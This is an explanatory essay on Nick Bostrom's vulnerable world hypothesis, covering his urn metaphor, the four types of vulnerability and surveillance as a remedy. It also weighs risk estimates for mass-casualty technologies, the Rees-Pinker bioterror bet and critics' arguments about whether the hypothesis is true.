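# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for preventive surveillance of technology

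## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis?

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it polices individuals and governs relations between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper appeared in the journal *Global Policy* after circulating for about a year as a working paper.

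Much of the argument over the paper concerns surveillance. Some inventions might let a single person or a small group kill enormous numbers of people, and Bostrom holds that a general defence against such inventions would require watching everybody, everywhere, in real time. He does not conclude that the world should build such a system. How strongly the hypothesis supports building one depends on its exact terms.

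### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest some shade of gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom puts this down to luck, since he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise. He adds that we cannot put a ball back in the urn, because we cannot un-invent things.

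Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, so scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies could also be black balls. But a black ball must destroy the civilization "that invents it". The inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans amounted to a black-ball event for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom finds no clear case of inventions destroying the whole civilization that made them.

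Bostrom himself points out some of the urn metaphor's faults. In the simple version, the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, whereas researchers often have some idea of what their work will lead to. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours. He also suggests tying some of them together with elastic bands, because one invention brings others with it, and replacing the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors seeking gold, glory and citations.

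### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by running a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

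In this alternative history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret. But other physicists will make it too, and he has no good way to stop them. Few will stop publishing if he asks without giving a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. Ordinary progress in physics also brings the idea closer, until any inventive science student could work it out. The real Szilard did ask colleagues not to publish their work on fission. Some agreed, but others wanted their papers in the journals or considered openness a sacred value.

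Suppose next that the United States tries a research ban. Szilard persuades Albert Einstein, and the two persuade President Roosevelt (they did write to him, and the American government eventually launched the Manhattan Project). The government shuts university physics departments and confines nuclear research to guarded laboratories, but it cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists who can no longer work in their field speculate about the danger, and some guess right. One tells a colleague to impress him, and another publishes because he thinks the ban does more harm than good. Careless employees leak information, spies collect it, and scientists abroad, whom the ban does not cover, make the discovery independently.

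Probability also works against the ban. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. For 500 physicists with a one per cent chance each, it exceeds 99 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors had earlier described a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, so even a very unwise act becomes likely once enough of them are free to take it alone. Bostrom can cite a real case from 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published Howard Morland's article on the secret of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Morland defended it by arguing that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from criticism.

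The remaining option is to control the materials. No government could eliminate metal. It could ban glass production and seize window panes, batteries and magnets, but glass fragments would remain in the landscape for a long time and some people would hide what they had. Bostrom thinks the political will for such measures would probably appear only after a few cities had been destroyed. By then, nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to "see what would happen" would be building bombs from whatever the authorities had missed. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, policed through informant networks, raids and on-the-spot executions for possession. In the pessimistic scenario, there is a civil war with nuclear weapons, which might end only when nobody can build a bomb any longer.

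The story supports the view that the difficulty of making nuclear weapons is a fact of physics that nobody chose and nobody in 1933 could have known. It is not evidence that some other invention, still in the urn, has the properties of the imaginary bomb.

### The definition and its terms

Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The predicted devastation depends on both continued development and the persistence of the default condition, so, as Bostrom notes, a world in which the hypothesis is true could still survive. The hypothesis doesn't include a date by which people would acquire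 these capabilities.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. One is that states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping seriously illegal acts before they happen. No state can make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Murders still happen, for instance, though states try hard to prevent them. A society can tolerate this as long as a single murderer can do only limited damage.

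Global governance is also limited. States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, especially when they see vital national security interests at stake.

The remaining feature is a wide range of human motives across a large population. Many people and governments act to a substantial degree from self-interest, seeking money, power, status or convenience. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, so the threat of punishment does little to deter them.

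Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the term more broadly to include gaps in a state's control over the people within its borders, and he treats anarchy as a matter of degree.

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom notes that such a death toll, as a share of population, is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

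Bostrom could have set the threshold at human extinction, and he sketches a separate "existential-risk" version that comes close to this. He set it lower because he wanted to know when the results of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, and extinction seemed to him more than that argument needed. Even people who are deeply suspicious of government surveillance, he writes, would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Similarly, someone who values national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so a person can accept it without thinking extinction at all likely.

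Vulnerabilities can appear and later disappear. In the easy nukes story, the vulnerable period starts with the discovery and ends if someone finds an affordable protection against the bombs, or if technology regresses so far that nobody can make them. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and its safety depends on what Bostrom calls stabilization, which means changing the default condition enough that the vulnerability does not end in catastrophe.

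### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways technology could cause devastation into four types. His model for Type-1 is easy nukes. A Type-1 technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Whether a technology qualifies depends on how much harm one use does and how many people are able and willing to use it.

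In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have the means to devastate civilization, and the default condition gives them an incentive to use those means. Bostrom illustrates this with a variation on the Cold War that he calls "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, many of them on submarines, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with making the standoff more stable. In Bostrom's scenario, submarines are easy to track, one warhead's explosion destroys others over a much larger radius, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have escaped relatively unharmed, or could have believed it would. Even if neither government wanted a war, fear that the other was about to attack could have led one of them to strike first.

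In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. No powerful actor is involved. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the same emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the roughly three degrees actually forecast. He also imagines that fossil fuels are cheaper and more plentiful and that clean energy is more expensive. Ordinary driving and electricity use would then be enough to cause the devastation.

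Type-0 is devastation by accident. Bostrom illustrates it with two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1942 the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was fortunate the mistake was in the 1954 calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

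For Type-0, Bostrom requires that even well-coordinated actors would have decided to proceed and would have been wrong about the risk. An ignited atmosphere is an impure example because the scientists, had they known of a one per cent risk, might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The disaster would then be due to rivalry as well as bad luck, and would belong to Type-2a. Bostrom also includes in Type-2a a race to build machine superintelligence in which a developer must either launch before its system is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. His purer example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle-physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Published analyses put the chance of this at practically zero, but an analysis can contain a hidden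 flaw, as the one for Castle Bravo did.

Surveillance of individuals matters much more for some of these types than for others. It is central to Type-1. In the "worse global warming" scenario, a state does not need to catch each polluter in the act, because dangerous emissions take years to build up and it can penalize polluters afterwards. In the "safe first strike" scenario, the dangerous parties are states, and a government's perfect control over its citizens does not restrain the government itself. So even if the hypothesis is true, whether it supports surveillance of individuals depends on which type of vulnerability makes it true.

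### Forerunners

The worry is much older than the name. On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction" (Hansard, 1945). Russell took it as certain that atomic bombs would become more destructive and much cheaper. He had no faith in "paper prohibitions", which nobody could enforce, and wanted a single international body, strong enough to fight a great power, to have sole control of atomic energy. He feared war between states, so in Bostrom's terms his concern is closest to Type-2a and his remedy is global governance.

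Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, thought it impossible to take measures against every future scientific invention, and thought Parliament could deal only with the secrets it knew about. Bostrom's paper addresses the problem Maugham set aside, which is what general protection would require when nobody knows which invention is coming.

The *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes Russell's speech as arguably an early expression of the idea, but says that nobody before Bostrom had defined it precisely. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that such early warnings dealt only with nuclear war because people then knew of no other technology that could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

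By the end of the twentieth century, the fear had shifted from states to individuals. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and their products might copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", which is recognizably a Type-1 vulnerability. The astronomer Martin Rees followed in 2003 with a book-length warning, *Our Final Century*.

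Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He recognized that this would require verification on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with privacy. Bostrom thinks relinquishment is sensible for particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways of enriching uranium. He finds it hopeless as a general solution because a complete halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

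### What Bostrom claims, and what he leaves open

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He claims only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This is weaker than saying it is probably true, and someone who thought the odds were about even could agree with him. He describes his contribution as a set of concepts for thinking about the problem.

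Bostrom argues that stronger preventive policing and global governance would protect against a wide range of vulnerabilities. He considers this a *pro tanto* reason in their favour, meaning one that counts for something but can be outweighed by other reasons. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who thinks it has a one in ten chance of being true should give the reason about a tenth of the weight that someone certain of it would. He offers "no judgment" on the overall balance. He discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government only briefly, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are slight.

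Much of this has been lost in retellings. When Bostrom presented the idea at the TED conference in 2019, the news site Futurism reported him as arguing that mass surveillance "will be necessary" to stop some technology from destroying humanity, which turns a conditional claim into a forecast. A commenter under the EA Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes the claim too narrowly, saying that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only for a biological technology so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. In the summary of his paper, Bostrom writes that civilization would need real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with any invention that suddenly puts mass destruction within everyone's reach. He is more cautious in the body of the paper, where he writes that such surveillance "may" be necessary to stabilize a Type-1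 vulnerability.

Bostrom restated the argument for general readers in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a February 2021 essay written with van der Merwe for the online magazine *Aeon*. The essay gives only the intuitive wording of the hypothesis and leaves out Type-0. It keeps the "High-tech Panopticon", Bostrom's picture of a society in which everyone wears a recording device that computers monitor in real time. Bostrom and van der Merwe concede that none of the remedies they discuss "seems very appealing". They still treat the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and they too decline to say whether the arguments favor surveillance on balance.

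Bostrom later put one of the dangers more strongly in a November 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, saying that a worldwide totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might itself count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough.

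## When could a few people devastate civilization?

A technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability even if it is more expensive or harder to use than the bombs in the easy nukes story. The more destructive a single incident is, the harder the technology can be to use and still leave civilization exposed.

### Three imaginary weapons

Bostrom compares three hypothetical cases. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which definitely counts as Type-1. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not count as Type-1, because most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group would become considerably more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they produce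 a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years in that world.

In Bostrom's nuclear cases, the danger is that hundreds of people would each destroy one city. He concedes that a person who could easily build one hydrogen bomb would still struggle to build hundreds and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But separate attackers would not need to coordinate or share a motive. One might act from ideological hatred, another for revenge or ransom, and another because of a delusion. He adds that after the first such attack, everyone would know that an individual could do this.

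Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and one in a million is 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion. Counting deaths alone, his threshold for devastation is about 1.23 billion. If each attack kills a million people, devastation takes 1,230 attacks, so about 15 per cent of the 8,200 would have to succeed. If one attack can kill 1.23 billion, only one of the 8,200 has to succeed. A weapon that kills 1.23 billion people can therefore be more than a thousand times harder to use than one that kills a million and still be as dangerous to civilization.

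### The expected number of attacks

One successful attack with a bio-doom weapon would be enough to devastate civilization. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the 8,200 people who would use such a weapon has the means to do so, and that 1 in 10 of those succeeds. The expected number of successes is 8,200 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 0.82. If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−0.82), or about 56 per cent. Both fractions are illustrative guesses, and Bostrom gives no figures for either.

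Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, changing any one of them by a given factor has the same effect as changing another.

| Change to any one input | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 100 | 0.0082 | 0.8% |
| Divide by 10 | 0.082 | 8% |
| Halve | 0.41 | 34% |
| No change | 0.82 | 56% |
| Double | 1.64 | 81% |
| Multiply by 10 | 8.2 | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error in just one can turn a remote danger into a probable one, or a probable one into a near certainty.

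### Why halving the residual may barely help

In the table, halving the number of people who want to cause mass death cuts the chance of an attack from 56 to 34 per cent, a reduction of about two-fifths. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities.

He starts with a technology that an average person can use but whose destructiveness is uncertain. Suppose 820 people would each carry out a successful attack, and a programme to change people's motives reduces them to 410. The programme prevents devastation only if it would take 411 to 820 attacks, because the remaining 410 attackers could cause it with fewer, and the original 820 could not have caused it with more.

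How likely that is depends on the range of possible numbers. Bostrom suggests a roughly uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale, so devastation is about as likely to take between 10 and 100 attackers as between 100 and 1,000. A factor of two covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of one order of magnitude. If the possible numbers span six orders of magnitude, the chance of landing in the gap is 0.30/6, or 5 per cent. If they span three, it is 0.30/3, or 10 per cent. These results match Bostrom's figures, though he says only that the range covers "several" orders of magnitude. His own example runs from a technology that lets one person kill a million people to one that lets one person kill everybody. That range is about 3.9 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of nearly 8 per cent.

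The estimate holds only if there are many potential attackers to begin with. When the expected number of successes is well below one, removing half the attackers almost halves the risk, for example from 8 to 4 per cent. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which a new technology might at first need special equipment, so that for some years only people with bioscience training in a particular type of laboratory could use it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then reduce the risk noticeably and allow time for other measures.

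### How long would a civilization last?

The calculation so far leaves out time, which John Sotos includes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, and suspected that biotechnology destroys them early.

His model has two inputs. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use always works, the chance that civilization survives for *y* years is

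C(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

The same mathematics applies to Szilard's physicists, where one person's decision to publish was enough to end the secret. Setting C(*y*) to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years when *P* is small. The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.

Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. He counts only people who can obtain nuclear weapons and deliver enough of them, although the designs are fairly well known. With *E* at 2, a median survival of 1,000 years requires *P* to be no more than 0.00035. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise *E*, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He concedes that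 far fewer people engineer organisms, but capable people might come from this pool of authors if somebody discovered a suitable technique.

With *E* at 10,000 and *P* at one in ten million, the median survival time is about 700 years, but the chance of destruction reaches 1 per cent within ten years. Sotos also imagines hospitals in which a million people routinely engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over ten years, *P* would have to be below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature".

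But he has no data for *P*, which matters as much as *E*. With *E* at 180,000, a *P* of one in a million gives a median survival of about four years, and a *P* of one in a hundred million gives nearly 400. Bostrom's figure for the residual suggests one way to estimate *P*. If one specialist in a million would use such a weapon once in a 40-year career, *P* is one in 40 million and the median is about 150 years. This assumes that specialists are as likely as anyone else to want mass death and that every attempt succeeds.

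Sotos notes that, for a given average *P*, a population is less safe if *P* varies from person to person than if everyone has the same *P*. In the extreme case, one capable person with a *P* of 1 ends civilization at once, even if everyone else is harmless. Uncertainty about the average, however, raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose *E* is 10,000 and *P* is equally likely to be zero or one in five million. Putting the average of those two values into the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. Calculating the chance for each value and then averaging the results gives 57 per cent, because nobody ever attacks if *P* is zero. The paper's median survival times are therefore too short as forecasts for anyone who seriously doubts that *P* is as high as Sotos assumes.

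The model also keeps *E* and *P* constant. If *E* grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190. Effective defences would lower *E*, but Sotos doubts that they would arrive quickly enough. Doctors would have to detect an attack and identify the agent, and then somebody would have to develop a remedy and make perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold.

### Who would want to do it?

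Bostrom bases his figure of one in a million on human variety. He thinks some small fraction of people would choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating, so a large enough population will contain some of them. This makes it plausible that some people would devastate civilization if they could, but it doesn't establish whether they are one in a million or one in a billion, which would be about eight people worldwide.

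Bostrom briefly cites two actual groups: al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. These cases show that organized groups have wanted weapons of mass destruction. They are weaker evidence that many people would choose to end civilization, because a group can want to destroy a city without wanting to kill billions.

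Bostrom also points to malicious hackers. Some have disabled city services for ransom, while others have acted from political conviction or curiosity. He expects far fewer people to be willing to use nuclear weapons, but thinks their psychology may be similar.

For contagious diseases, the group may be smaller still. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a 2021 *New Statesman* article written with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, the astronomer Martin Rees argues that governments and terrorists with specific aims will always hesitate to release a biological weapon because nobody can predict where it will spread. He and Pinker instead fear a "deranged loner" with biotechnical expertise who thinks there are too many people on the planet and doesn't care who dies. An extortionist might destroy one city in the hope that others will pay, but he has little use for a plague that could kill him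 and everyone who might pay him. The residual is therefore probably larger for city-destroying bombs, which take many attackers, than for a pathogen that takes only one. Using one in a million for both, as the arithmetic above does, probably overstates the danger from the pathogen relative to the bombs.

Pinker thinks few people are eager for senseless destruction. Otherwise, he argues, every city would have daily bombings, shootings and sabotage, but such attacks are rare enough to make headlines. This is good evidence that there aren't many such people, but it is compatible with one in a million. A city of ten million would then have ten of them. If each attacked once in 50 years, the city would have one attack every five years, which is consistent with the sporadic violence Pinker describes. Political conditions might also change the number, and some critics of surveillance fear that a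 repressive state would radicalize people.

The record of biological attacks is also reassuring, up to a point. Pinker counts two successful cases of bioterrorism. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States killed five. But the attackers used the biology available at the time, so these cases are better evidence of how hard such attacks have been than of what the same people would have done with an easier and deadlier weapon.

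### Motive without competence

Pinker also objects that few of the people who want mass death could cause it. To estimate the danger, he says, we have to multiply the already small number who want it by the fraction with the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a "superbug". He adds that lone evil geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats, and that complex plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance.

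This objection concerns the figure of 1 in 1,000 for those who have the means in the calculation above. Even if that figure is right for the general population, it may be too high for the residual. The rage or delusion that makes someone want to kill billions may also make it hard for him to finish a degree, hold a laboratory job or work patiently for a year. If only 1 in 100,000 of the residual has the means, the chance of at least one success falls from 56 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

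The need for a team adds another difficulty. In moderately easy bio-doom, five people have to work together for a year without any of them backing out or going to the police. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing either, the team holds together 59 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, that falls to 3 per cent. The 8,200 people in the residual are scattered across the world and many would never meet another member, but even if they all did, they could form at most 1,640 such teams. Recruitment can overcome part of this problem. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, for example, brought together people who might never have acted alone.

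Rees answers that even one success is too many if its damage spreads around the world. That is a strong reason to take precautions against unlikely disasters, and a 0.8 per cent chance of billions of deaths would justify a great deal of effort. But the vulnerable world hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, so Rees's reply supports caution about biotechnology without showing that the hypothesis is true.

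Sotos's extreme case answers the objection more directly. Someone in the residual who lacks the skills to end civilization may acquire them for that purpose, and one success would be enough, however rare such people are. The objection still holds to the extent that years of training are an obstacle, and that the person might change his mind or attract attention along the way.

Bostrom's definition also provides a reply to Pinker's objection, because a Type-1 technology must be easy to use relative to the damage it does. At the easiest end of the range, it requires no special skill. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that such a technology exists yet. It would be weaker if laboratory work became simpler, or if a tool such as an AI model could supply the expertise an attacker lacked.

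Like Joy, Rees and Pinker contrast small-scale biotechnology with nuclear weapons, and they add that amateurs now practise biotechnology as a hobby. In 2011 two research groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesized the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could do the same with smallpox. These were professional scientists who did not wish to harm anyone, so their work is evidence only of capability, but it suggests that a single laboratory can be enough for a dangerous project.

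### The bet between Rees and Pinker

On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack, and he counted people who needed hospital treatment as casualties. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe, and he thought governments would enforce regulations on dangerous technology about as well as they enforce drug laws. Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400, with the winnings to go to charity.

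Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties within six months. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most scientists believed that the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would mean Pinker had won. But he and Rees agreed that they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and postponed the decision.

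Rees and Pinker settled on a test in 2022, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, that the criterion and deadline came from the forecasting site Metaculus. A Metaculus question that matches these terms, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

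He wrote in his letter that winning the bet "does not resolve the scientific question", and he told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought that the odds had tilted towards a leak. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that in January 2025, after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin most likely, but with low confidence. The CIA is not a public health agency, so its view would not have counted towards the bet even if it had come earlier.

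The bet is a poor test of Type-1 vulnerability for other reasons too. Proof of a leak from the Wuhan laboratory would have won Rees his $400, but a leak would have been an accident, so it would not have shown that anyone in the apocalyptic residual could kill on that scale. A million casualties is also far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The absence of a deliberate attack on the scale of the bet is only weak evidence that the risk was negligible. Even if the chance of an attack had been 4 per cent a year, there would have been about an even chance of none in the eighteen years from 2003 to 2020.

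## Is the hypothesis likely to be true?

Rees and Pinker bet on one kind of disaster within a fixed period. The vulnerable world hypothesis covers every technology that people might ever develop, so it is much harder to test. Bostrom does not try to prove it, but his paper contains the premises of an argument for it. The variety of possible inventions is enormous, researchers keep finding more of them, and nobody can un-invent the bad ones. Civilization has survived so far, but Bostrom calls this luck, because nobody was choosing inventions carefully. If these premises are right, people should not expect to keep drawing from the urn forever without finding a black ball.

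### Unsuspected dangers

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) warns against dismissing the idea because it lies outside ordinary experience. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but it takes a good deal of modern physics to understand why two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, should destroy a city when they come together quickly.

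Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in inert oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire might then spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has only roughly checked the details. If they are right, a world can be vulnerable for a very long time while no one in it has any reason to suspect it.

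On Earth, the difficulty of making fissile material, rather than the price of energy, protects people from cheap nuclear weapons. Nielsen estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 wholesale, and that the American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars.

These examples show that a black ball is conceivable, but not how many inventions are black balls, and even a very large urn might contain none. Nielsen also expects that people will never discover most possible technologies, because there are far too many ways of arranging matter for any intelligence to search. A black ball might therefore exist but never be drawn. The loose version of the hypothesis would then be true, but the exact version, in which people acquire the dangerous capabilities, could still be false.

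A later invention can make an earlier one harmless, as Bostrom accepts. Being unable to un-invent a dangerous technology is therefore a problem only if protection against it never arrives or arrives too late.

The appeal to luck has a different weakness, because calling survival lucky assumes the danger in dispute. Careless people would also survive if nothing in the urn could kill them. There is some independent evidence of the danger of nuclear war. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding one. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. If the pessimists are right, the world has already come close to a Type-2a disaster,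 but that is little evidence about whether individuals will ever have comparable power.

### What the past record can show

Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions without drawing a black ball, and every draw has the same unknown chance of being black. Someone who initially considered every value of that chance equally likely should now put the probability that the next ball is black at about 1 in 1,000. After *n* safe draws, the probability of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about 50 per cent for the next 1,000 draws.

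Suppose a second person starts with even odds that the urn contains no black balls, and otherwise agrees with the first. After the same 1,000 safe draws, she should be 99.9 per cent sure that there are none, and her probability of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws is only 0.05 per cent. The two people have seen the same draws, but their different starting assumptions lead to estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

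Both calculations also treat old and new inventions alike. Nielsen points out that even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult for most of history. A long run of safe inventions from that period is therefore poor evidence about a new technology like genetic engineering.

Nature's long safety record is weak evidence about what deliberate research might find. Some people also argue from survival that if disaster were easy to cause, it would have happened by now and nobody would be here to discuss it. For example, if water could easily turn into "ice-nine", a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches, it would have done so by chance during the Earth's billions of years. Nielsen replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways water molecules can fit together, whereas a scientist who understands water can look specifically for the dangerous ones.

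Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, and no technology has yet caused a disaster on that scale. This is real evidence about the inventions of the past. Human extinction would leave no one to record it, but the survivors of a disaster at Bostrom's threshold would remember it, so survivorship bias is less of a problem here. There may be precedents on a smaller scale. Bostrom cites Jared Diamond's view that the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde suffered environmental collapse after cutting down their own forests. If Diamond is right, the damage built up through many people's ordinary behaviour, as it does in a Type-2b vulnerability.

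### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards anything like easy nukes. He grants that Bostrom does not say it is. But many people in the technology industry were then claiming that tools such as guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these tools.

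Bostrom quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes his colleague Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

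This is good evidence against a steady move towards a Type-1 vulnerability. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, like the one in the easy nukes story. No one could have foreseen Hiroshima from a graph of the power of single bombs up to 1944. The per-dollar figure also includes money that an attacker may not have to spend, because, as a reader of Hanson's post objected, a thief does not pay to develop the weapon he steals. Sandberg's index shows how fast the destructive power of states grew, which is the trend that matters for Type-2a vulnerabilities.

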